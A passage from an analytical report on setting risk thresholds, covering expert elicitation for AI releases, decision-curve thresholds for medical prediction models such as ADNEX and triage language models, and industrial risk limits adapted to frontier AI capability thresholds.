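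There is a larger obstacle to using either panel for a deployment threshold. Both estimated the risk from AI in general over years or decades, whereas a company needs the extra risk from releasing one model. Step-by-step risk models come closer to this. An expert might put the chance that criminals try to use the coding assistant against hospitals at 50%, that they get past its safeguards at 20%, that they then break into a hospital network at 30%, and that the damage reaches 300 deaths at 10%. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the attack is

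0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3%.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, has elicited experts' estimates for risk models of this kind. Some of the steps have track records, such as how often attackers get into a hospital network, so an analyst can write seed questions about them even though the whole chain has never occurred. But errors in the steps multiply, so if all four figures are a third too high, the result is about three times the correct figure. These models also cover only the harm, so the company still has to get the value of the benefit from another source.

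### How the wording changes the estimate

The AI Impacts project has surveyed AI researchers about extinction since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which each respondent got one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

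| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

The last question got higher answers than the other question without a time limit. It should have got lower ones, because losing control of an AI system is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The 2022 survey found the same medians, 5% for the broader question and 10% for the last one, and the difference between the 2023 means is larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to imagine when the question names a particular cause.

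A company with a limit of 7% for this outcome would be over it with both wordings if it used the mean, but with only one if it used the median. Other changes to a question can shift estimates far more. Grace and colleagues mention a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of other improbable events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed.

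In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first question, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. Wording alone can't explain this result, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and picked from ranges instead of typing a number.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 1,580 researchers took part, about a tenth of those invited. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median rose as much in about a year as it had moved with the change of wording in 2023. Because the question stayed the same, a change in opinion is a reasonable explanation, though a different mix of respondents could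 also have contributed. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers publish less than they used to.

The survey touched on benefits by asking what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future; 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Answering requires some weighing of good against bad, but an answer such as "slower" doesn't measure how much risk a respondent would accept for a given benefit.

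An interviewer can check whether wording affects experts' answers by asking each expert the same question in two ways. If an expert gives a 5% probability to extinction from AI and 10% to extinction from loss of control of AI, the interviewer can point out that the second is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Which answers have to change can be determined by logic for estimates of facts, but not for most trade-offs.

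### Two experts who agree and a panel that doesn't

Averaging experts' probabilities and values separately, then combining the two averages, can produce a decision that every expert on the panel opposes, even when each has given good probabilities and honest limits.

Expert A thinks a release has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and her break-even probability is 12%. Expert B thinks the chance is 0.1%, and his break-even probability is 0.2%. So both favour release. If the benefit is worth 1, the break-even formula gives a harm of 7.3 for A (0.88/0.12) and 499 for B (0.998/0.002).

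| | Probability of harm | Harm, if the benefit is 1 | Break-even probability | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 7.3 | 12% | +0.17 |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 499 | 0.2% | +0.50 |
| Averages of the first two columns | 5.05% | 253 | 0.39% | −11.8 |

The averaged risk is 13 times the averaged panel's limit, so the panel rejects a release that both members want. The averages describe someone nearly as worried as A about the probability and nearly as worried as B about the severity, but neither expert is that worried about both.

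Averaging the probabilities and harms separately goes wrong because the expected loss is their product, pL. It is 0.73 for A and 0.50 for B, which averages 0.62. Multiplying the average probability by the average harm gives 12.8 instead. The two calculations agree only if the experts' probabilities and harm estimates are uncorrelated. Giving one expert more weight hardly helps. If each expert's weight is the same for probability and harm, the panel still rejects the release unless one expert has about 99% of the weight.

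Averaging the break-even probabilities instead of the harm values gives a limit of (12% + 0.2%)/2 = 6.1%. This is above 5.05%, so the panel approves the release, although nobody has changed an answer.

The two averages differ because they use different units. If the benefit is set to 1 for both experts, B's 499 dominates the average over A's 7.3. Averaging the break-even probabilities amounts to setting the difference in value between a harmful release and a safe one to 1 for each expert, so neither can dominate. The experts' answers don't show which unit is right, because a gamble shows how one person compares two outcomes, not whether the benefit matters equally to both experts.

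For one release with one harm, averaging the break-even probabilities always leads to approval when every expert is in favour, as long as each expert has the same weight in both averages. If each expert's probability is below their own limit, the average probability must be below the average limit. But a company might reasonably want different weights for the two averages. Suppose A does much better on the seed questions, and Cooke's method gives her 90% of the weight for the probability. Knowing the facts doesn't give her more say over values, so the limits keep equal weights. The group's probability is then 9.01% against a limit of 6.1%, and the panel again rejects a release that both experts favour.

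Equal weights can also fail when there is more than one harm. Suppose a release could cause widespread fraud or a cyberattack, and its benefit arrives either way. Each harm's break-even probability is then the benefit divided by the damage. Expert C gives fraud a 14% probability and a break-even probability of 20%, so its expected damage is 14/20, or 70% of the benefit. She gives the cyberattack a 0.1% probability and a break-even probability of 0.5%, which adds 20%. The total is 90%, so she favours release. Expert D has the same numbers with the harms swapped, and also favours release. After averaging, each harm has a probability of 7.05% and a break-even probability of 10.25%, so each harm's expected damage is 69% of the benefit. The total is 138%, so the panel rejects the release even though both experts favour it.

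An analyst could avoid these problems by averaging the experts' expected values, which are +0.17 for A and +0.50 for B. If every expert's expected value is positive, the average is too. But the average still depends on the unit, and it combines each expert's beliefs and values in one number, so the company can't update it on new evidence about the probability without going back to the individual answers.

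### What a panel should report

A and B agree only because they hold different beliefs about a fact, so it isn't obvious that the panel should respect their agreement. The table shows the result of comparing each expert's estimate with each expert's limit.

| | A's limit (12%) | B's limit (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's estimate (10%) | Release | Hold back |
| B's estimate (0.1%) | Release | Release |

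If A is right about the probability, the risk is 50 times what B would accept, and B is voting for a release he would oppose if he knew what A knows. If B is right, they should both vote for release. If they discuss their evidence and settle on 1%, A will still favour release but B will oppose it. They voted the same way despite a disagreement about values, which somebody will have to resolve.

So when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, two votes in favour are a poor reason to release the system, and the averaged verdict of −11.8 is no better a reason to hold it back. The experts should first try to narrow the gap between their estimates, using a method such as SHELF or Delphi, and only then compare the resulting probability with their limits. If they can't narrow it, the company should treat the probability as uncertain and not count the vote as agreement.

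The panel's report should present the probability and the limits separately. For the probability, it should give the exact question, each expert's estimate before and after discussion, how the panel combined the estimates, and how the experts did on any seed questions. For the limits, it should list each expert's answer and the benefit she had in mind, without weighting the answers by performance on seed questions, which don't test values. It should also record how each expert would vote if she used her own estimate, so that readers can see whether using the shared estimate changed anyone's vote.

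The company can use these answers to tabulate how many experts would accept the release at each level of risk. In the invented panel of five, where the limits for the hospital attack were 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, three experts would accept a risk of 3.5%. If discussion leaves a plausible range of 1.5% to 6%, four would accept the release at the bottom of the range and only one at the top. A majority would accept the release only if the risk is no higher than 4%, so the company would learn more from evidence about whether the risk is above or below 4% than from asking the five experts for their limits again.

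## Setting thresholds for medical AI from elicited trade-offs

To act on a model's predictions, a hospital needs an operating threshold, the predicted probability at which doctors intervene. It can work out the threshold by asking clinicians how many unnecessary interventions they would accept for each necessary one.

### From nine unnecessary operations to 10%

Suppose a clinician would accept at most nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. By the medical threshold formula, she should operate when the probability of cancer is above 10%. In general, accepting w unnecessary interventions per needed one gives a threshold of

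t = 1 / (1 + w).

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, and a common recommendation is to operate extensively at 10% or above. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary extensive operations per cancer, while one who chooses 40% accepts only 1.5, so they differ by a factor of nearly 13 in how they weigh the two outcomes against each other.

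The nine-to-one ratio applies only to women right at the threshold. In a study of 894 women, 578 had an ADNEX risk of 10% or higher. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, which is 0.4 unnecessary operations per cancer. A clinician who thinks the nine-to-one ratio describes everyone above the threshold may reject 10% as reckless, so the interviewer should ask about ten women who each have a 10% risk.

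The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%, even if nobody's values changed. The interviewer should therefore tell clinicians how effective the treatment is, and the hospital should recalculate the threshold when the evidence changes.

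### Why a statistical index can't choose the threshold

Developers often choose the threshold that maximises a statistical index, which seems to avoid the value judgement. The Youden index, a popular choice, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears.

Youden's index still contains a value judgement. One missed case lowers sensitivity by 1 divided by the number of people with the disease, and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1 divided by the number without it. If a share π of patients have the disease, a miss therefore counts (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 10%, a miss counts nine times as much. At 49%, the prevalence in the ADNEX study, it counts about as much as a false alarm. The ratio falls as prevalence rises,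 but a missed cancer is no less harmful to a woman because her hospital sees more cancers. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that such a ratio represents the decision-maker's preferences.

In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) compared ways to choose a threshold for ADNEX, using data in which 41% of tumours were malignant. They estimated that 95% of women with a missed cancer would die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15% of those with a detected cancer and 5% of those who had unnecessary surgery. Detecting 100 cancers would therefore prevent 80 cases of death or severe illness, 16 times the 5 caused by 100 unnecessary surgeries, which gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%.

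The table applies their sensitivities, specificities and harm estimates to 1,000 women. The last column counts only the harm that the model's errors cause.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Missed cancers | False alarms | Women severely harmed by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Estimated harms | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 10% | Common recommendation | 12 | 177 | 19 |
| 31% | Fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 44 |
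| 41% | Equal to the prevalence | 70 | 71 | 59 |

The 31% threshold results in 100 fewer errors than the 6% threshold but in harm to more than twice as many women. The choice between 6% and 10% hardly matters, so an interviewer wouldn't need such precise answers from clinicians. The 6% threshold still involves a value judgement, because it counts a death and a severe complication, such as a blood clot, as equally bad. Missed cancers presumably cause more of the deaths, so a patient who thinks death is much worse should want an even lower threshold.

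A model's score on an index can also fall when its probabilities become more accurate. In the study of 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, more women crossed the 10% threshold, including many with benign tumours. The Youden index fell from 0.60 to 0.40, and the share of correct classifications fell from 79% to 69%.

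The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) has a different weakness, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. If a programmer divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

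### Net benefit and the decision to deploy

Net benefit measures how useful a model is to someone with a particular threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the number of detected cases that would offset them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so each false alarm offsets a quarter of a detected cancer.

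Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and at a threshold of 10% a model finds 80 of them and raises 200 false alarms. Its net benefit is

80/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (1/9) = 0.058.

This is as good as finding 58 cancers with no false alarms. Treating everyone would find all 100 cancers but treat 900 people needlessly, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0. Treating nobody also scores 0, so the model is better than either.

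Clinicians who disagree about the threshold can repeat the calculation across the range of thresholds they propose. A graph of the results is called a decision curve. The counts in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Cancers found | False alarms | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 800 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| 5% | 90 | 350 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
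| 10% | 80 | 200 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | 100 | 0.035 | −0.125 |

If the clinicians' thresholds range from 5% to 20%, they disagree about which patients to treat, but they should all want to use the model. Someone with a threshold of 1% should treat everyone instead, because two of the 102 patients the model clears at that threshold have cancer, a risk of about 2%. A model is better than treating everyone only if the patients it clears have an average risk below the threshold, and better than treating nobody only if the patients it flags have an average risk above it.

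ADNEX passes both tests at 10%. Cancer was present in 6% of the women it cleared and 72% of those it flagged. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for extensive surgery on everyone. This difference is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women without missing any cancers. According to Van Calster and colleagues, ADNEX did better than both alternatives at every threshold from 5% to 40%. The clinicians' disagreement is therefore no reason to keep ADNEX out of use, though hospitals may set different operating thresholds.

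The advantage also has to outweigh the burden of using the model. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfect. The analyst divides 1 by the answer and subtracts the result from the net benefit. An answer of 50 would reduce the net benefit by 0.02, which is more than ADNEX's whole advantage over giving everyone extensive surgery. But ADNEX needs only an ultrasound scan, a blood test and some basic information, so most clinicians would probably give a much higher number.

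### What patients and clinicians accept

In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013), 72 patients and 50 health professionals did a discrete-choice experiment about CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer. They chose between a standard scan and an enhanced one that found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each of which led to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms, which implies a threshold of 0.08%. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most the study offered, so their threshold was 0.02% or lower.

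These answers may not have been settled views. About a third of the people who had accepted the maximum changed their minds when the researchers reminded them of the harms. Participants knew that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, but they may not have worked out that 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations.

The median patient's answer also implies, surprisingly, that patients should want everyone to skip the standard scan and have a colonoscopy, if colonoscopy finds every cancer. The standard scan misses 15% of cancers, so the people it clears still have a risk of about 0.03%, which is above the patients' threshold. An interviewer should put both implications to patients before using their answers.

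For polyps, which can develop into cancer, Boone and colleagues report that the median patient accepted 22 false alarms per extra detection and the median professional accepted six. They seem to have counted false alarms among all 5,000 people instead of the 3,750 without polyps, and the correct ratios are about 16.5 and 4.5. The professionals' threshold for polyps is therefore about 18%, over 200 times their threshold for cancer. A model that reads these scans would need separate thresholds for polyps and cancer.

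Doctors' stated thresholds may not match what they do. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 214 doctors at Cleveland Clinic hospitals about drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. The median doctor considered a 5% chance of a clot to be high risk, and would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. Since the drugs prevent about 46% of clots, the second answer implies a threshold of 1/(50 × 0.46), or 4.3%, though the paper reports 5.4%. But in records of 47,889 patients at the same hospitals, doctors gave the drugs to half of the patients whose predicted risk was only 1.25%.

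The survey may have encouraged the answer of 5%, which was the midpoint of a scale from 0% to 10%. The 1.25% is also hard to interpret, because it was calculated from a prediction model's risk estimates, not the doctors' own. A doctor who thinks every patient's risk is four times as high as it is could follow a 5% threshold and appear to use 1.25%. The gap could reflect doctors' mistaken estimates of risk, the pressure on hospitals to prevent clots, or a real difference between what doctors say and what they value. For comparison, a cost-effectiveness analysis put the threshold at 1%, or 0.3% if costs don't matter.

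At a Copenhagen hospital, an algorithm that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) then asked radiology staff, including secretaries and administrators, what error rates they would accept from humans and from AI. On average, 44 people accepted 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. These averages exclude one person who accepted 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answers about AI.

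Staff may have demanded more than either humans or AI could achieve. In an earlier test, the algorithm had an error rate of 13%, and human readers had rates of 10–14%. An acceptable error rate also can't provide an operating threshold, because it doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms or include the benefit. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether slightly worse accuracy would be worthwhile if the AI reduced radiologists' workload, a trade-off the poll left out.

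Patients may care less than these staff did about who makes the error. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with this eye condition ranked options that differed in several features. They cared much more about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result than about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

### Inferring the trade-off from a language model's decisions

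A language model that advises patients also trades off missed illness against false alarms, even if nobody has given it a threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) works out these trade-offs for emergency triage, which means deciding who needs to go to hospital immediately. It follows up a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, sent only 48% of emergencies to hospital and referred about 10% of other cases unnecessarily.

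For each written case, Yamin and colleagues asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked it what the patient should do. They then estimated the probability, t, at which the model switched to recommending emergency care. The model acted as though a missed emergency was (1 − t)/t times as bad as an unnecessary referral. For example, if it switched at 1 in 11, it treated a missed emergency as ten times as bad. Because this method uses the model's own probabilities, it avoids the ambiguity in the clot study, as long as the probabilities the model states are the ones that influence its advice.

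The researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning. Without instructions, the models treated missed emergencies as worse than unnecessary referrals, but by very different amounts. A hospital that installs one of these models without stating a trade-off therefore accepts a value judgement it hasn't seen, which may change with the next model.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse one error was than the other, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models followed the instructions closely when they used reasoning, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the stated ratios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios. A hospital should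 therefore measure the trade-off a model applies instead of assuming that it follows the prompt.

Yamin and colleagues argue that an unstated preference against referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's poor performance. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, sent roughly 50% more emergencies to hospital when they told it that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. But unnecessary referrals did not increase, although they normally would if only the threshold had changed. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed, and they could not reproduce the service's hidden instructions. The main analysis had only 64 emergencies. If each appeared in all 16 of the study's variations of patient details, they came from just four underlying cases.

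Even a model that follows instructions perfectly will apply the wrong trade-off if its probabilities are wrong, and most of these models were poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, and find the cut-off that minimises the weighted total of errors. But a modest sample may not be enough. When misses were weighted nine times as heavily as false alarms, the best cut-off for ADNEX among the 894 women was 6%. This corresponds to 15% after the probabilities are corrected, whereas the nine-to-one ratio implies 10%.

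### Whose values, and ranges that nobody elicited

Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients' and argue that patients' views matter more. This seems right for ovarian surgery, where the same woman suffers from either error. Her doctor can give her the estimated probability instead of a label such as "high risk" and let her choose her own threshold.

Patients have a weaker claim to set the threshold when their false alarms harm other people. At the median patient's limit, screening 5,000 people for bowel cancer could lead to 4,250 extra colonoscopies, which might delay the procedure for people with symptoms. A health service could reasonably set a stricter limit. It could use patients' answers to judge how bad a missed cancer is, and its own records to estimate the harm from delays. In emergencies, hospitals don't have time to ask each patient, so they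 have to set the threshold beforehand.

Combining groups still requires deciding how much each group's values count. Boone and colleagues chose to give patients and professionals equal weight and reported an overall median of 2,250 false alarms per cancer, which is neither group's view.

Many researchers choose a range of thresholds without asking anyone:

- *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defined the reasonable range as the thresholds at which the model did better than treating everyone or nobody. A model can't fail a test over a range chosen this way.
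- *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* used the prevalence, about 67.5%, plus or minus 20 points. At the middle of that range, a false alarm is about twice as bad as a missed case, which is odd for a screening test.
- *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* took its upper limit of 35% from the paper that introduced the model.
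- Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, included the cost of a missed case of opioid misuse among the settings that they tuned by a computer search, with candidate values of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their framework also has a step for eliciting weights from experts.

Vickers and colleagues also relied on their own judgement when they ended a decision curve for prostate biopsy at 20%, because they thought it unreasonable to require a higher risk before a biopsy. They gave their reason, so readers can at least disagree with it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* makes disagreement easier by converting its range of 5% to 30% into ratios. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for further tests, and at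 30% it is 2.3 times as bad.

A hospital can use an assumed range of thresholds, rather than an elicited one, to decide whether to deploy a model, provided that the range is wide and the model does better than the alternatives throughout it. The invented cancer model would pass for any range between 5% and 20%, so interviews that placed clinicians' thresholds there would not change the decision. Interviews could change it if they found clinicians or patients with thresholds near 1%. The hospital also needs a single operating threshold, or one per patient, before it can act on the model's predictions. Wynants and colleagues propose starting by asking for the lowest and highest sensible limits on the number of false alarms per detected case. Limits of 4 and 19 would give thresholds of 20% and 5%.

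## Setting thresholds for releasing frontier AI

A company that releases a frontier model has no records of the worst harms the model might cause, so it can't check its threshold against them as a hospital can check an operating threshold against its own patients' records. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants also have to limit accidents that are too rare to estimate from past counts, so their methods are a natural starting point.

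### How other industries set limits

Koessler and colleagues reviewed several of these industries and found three main ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Some regulators look at the risks people already take in everyday life, for example by driving. Most seem to copy a limit from another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, weigh costs against benefits.

The risks people accept in everyday life are weak evidence of the risks they would accept from AI. A driver chooses to drive and gets the benefit herself, whereas someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the system. Limits copied from other industries are consistent for some risks but not others. Many regulators cap an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending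 on the industry and country, so a company that wanted a lenient limit could easily find one to copy.

Shipping regulators started from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, using companies' revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not capture many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

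| Industry | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| Dutch nuclear | Accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Dutch nuclear | Accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million per year |
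| Dutch nuclear | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion per year |

A threshold's units matter as much as its number. At the aviation limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

The UK also has a lower limit of 1 in a million per plant-year, below which the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two limits, operators must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 can operate, but its operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

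The Dutch limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

10⁻⁵ / N² per year.

The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, although Koessler and colleagues call the decrease exponential. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, whereas a regulator who counted every death equally would require it to be only ten times less likely. If the benefit is the same, the break-even formula implies that an accident that kills 1,000 people is 10,000 times as bad as one that kills 10.

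### What an elicited trade-off would add

A standard gamble could replace revenue in the shipping method, because it directly measures how bad a respondent thinks a harm is relative to a benefit. The security engineer accepted up to a 4% chance of a hospital attack that kills 300 people in return for saving 100,000 programmers an hour a week for a year. This makes each death as bad as losing about 416,000 hours of the programmers' time, or about $21 million at $50 an hour. That is close to the $20 million that Pathfinder's pathologist put on his own life in the later exercise, so the engineer doesn't seem careless by this measure.

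The Dutch formula limits the probability of an accident that kills 300 people to about 1 in 90 million a year, so by that standard the engineer's limit of 4% is 3.6 million times too high. Part of the gap probably comes from what must be given up to meet each limit. A nuclear operator can add safety systems and go on selling electricity, but the engineer could only accept the risk or give up the whole assistant. If a week's work on safeguards would have cut the risk from 4% to 0.4%, she would probably have insisted on it.

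A company could therefore borrow the UK's two-part structure. A standard gamble would give the upper limit on risk, above which the experts would prefer no release. Questions about delay or cost would show how much more safety they want below that limit. If the company used only the standard gamble, it might treat 4% as a target and stop improving its safeguards at 3.9%.

The interviewer could also ask for separate limits on harms that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, with the benefit held constant, to find out whether the experts share the Dutch aversion to large accidents. She should show them the industrial limits only after they have answered, since a figure like 1 in a billion would strongly anchor their answers.

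Each limit needs a defined scope. US launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A company that elicits separate limits for cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons would need to check whether people would accept the total risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' frameworks often don't explain how to combine risks.

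The period over which to measure risk is harder to choose for AI than for a power plant. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a 12-month period could miss it. They also ask whether the baseline risk should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can argue that its own release adds little risk, and all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

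### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will lead to an attack next year, but evaluators can test what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold. A regulator or company first sets the risk threshold, then builds a step-by-step risk model of the harm to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements.

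Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year on the added risk of an attack on a power grid that kills 30,000 people, and analysts expect 20 attempts a year. The model may then add at most about

0.001 / 20 = 0.00005,

or 0.005 percentage points, to each attempt's chance of success.

Evaluators would struggle to detect such a small change directly. If 0.01% of attempts succeed without the model, they would need about 800,000 simulated attempts with the model and the same number without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

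The risk model makes the problem manageable by splitting an attempt into steps. Suppose that, without the AI model, attackers get into the grid's network in 10% of attempts, then take control of the equipment 5% of the time, and then cause a long enough outage 2% of the time. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 0.01%, which the AI model is allowed to raise to at most 0.015%. If the AI model helps only with the first step, it reaches that limit when attackers get into the network in 15% of attempts. About 700 attempts in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15%, so the company could use 15% as its capability threshold.

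This threshold is too lenient if the model also helps with the later steps. A model that makes each of the three steps 1.5 times as likely to succeed multiplies the overall rate by 1.5³, or about 3.4. That adds nearly 0.5% a year to the risk, almost five times the limit, even though the model has only just reached 15% on the first step.

The table shows how tenfold errors in the limit or the number of attempts would change the threshold, if the model helps only with the first step.

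| Limit on added risk per year | Attempts per year | Added success allowed per attempt | Capability threshold for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.005 points | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.0005 points | 10.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.05 points | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.0005 points | 10.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.05 points | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.00005 points | 10.05% |

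If analysts expect 20 attempts but there are 200, a model that reaches the 15% threshold adds about 1% risk a year, ten times the limit. Setting the limit itself ten times too high would also allow ten times too much risk. An elicited limit could plausibly be that far off, since correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion changed a stated 1% to 8.9%. Police and intelligence records could at least help correct the estimated number of attempts.

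The model might also encourage more people to try. If attempts rise from 20 to 30 a year while the success rate rises from 0.01% to 0.015%, the total risk rises from 0.2% to 0.45% a year. That increase is two and a half times the limit, even though the test result is within the threshold.

The stricter rows of the table would be hard to apply. Evaluators would need about 58,000 attempts in each group to distinguish 10.5% from 10%, so in practice any measurable help with the first step would have to count as crossing the threshold. Tightening the limit further would then change nothing, so the interviewer would have little reason to spend hours finding out whether an expert's limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

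Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose building such risk models as Bayesian networks, where the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. Analysts can update the estimates as evidence arrives, and a network could use a range for the number of attempts instead of assuming exactly 20. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

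### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues think that, until risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should only inform decisions. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more evaluations, perhaps with outside evaluators.

They give several reasons for having risk thresholds anyway. A company that has stated its limit in advance can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately for each may allow far more risk from one than from the other. Regulators who set only the limit also leave companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

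Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, if the company has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability is very beneficial. The first reason seems fair. But if the risk limit came from a gamble, making an exception for the benefits would count them twice, because the respondents already accepted a higher risk in return for them. An exception makes sense only if the benefits turn out to be larger than those in the gamble, and then the company should repeat the interviews.

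### What 166 experts agreed with

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how thresholds should be set. The researchers, from organisations including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the University of Oxford, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 people took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 130 people answered those on how to justify thresholds.

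| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Base risk thresholds on surveys of what a diverse set of experts finds acceptable | 0.63 |
| Base them on limits from other industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
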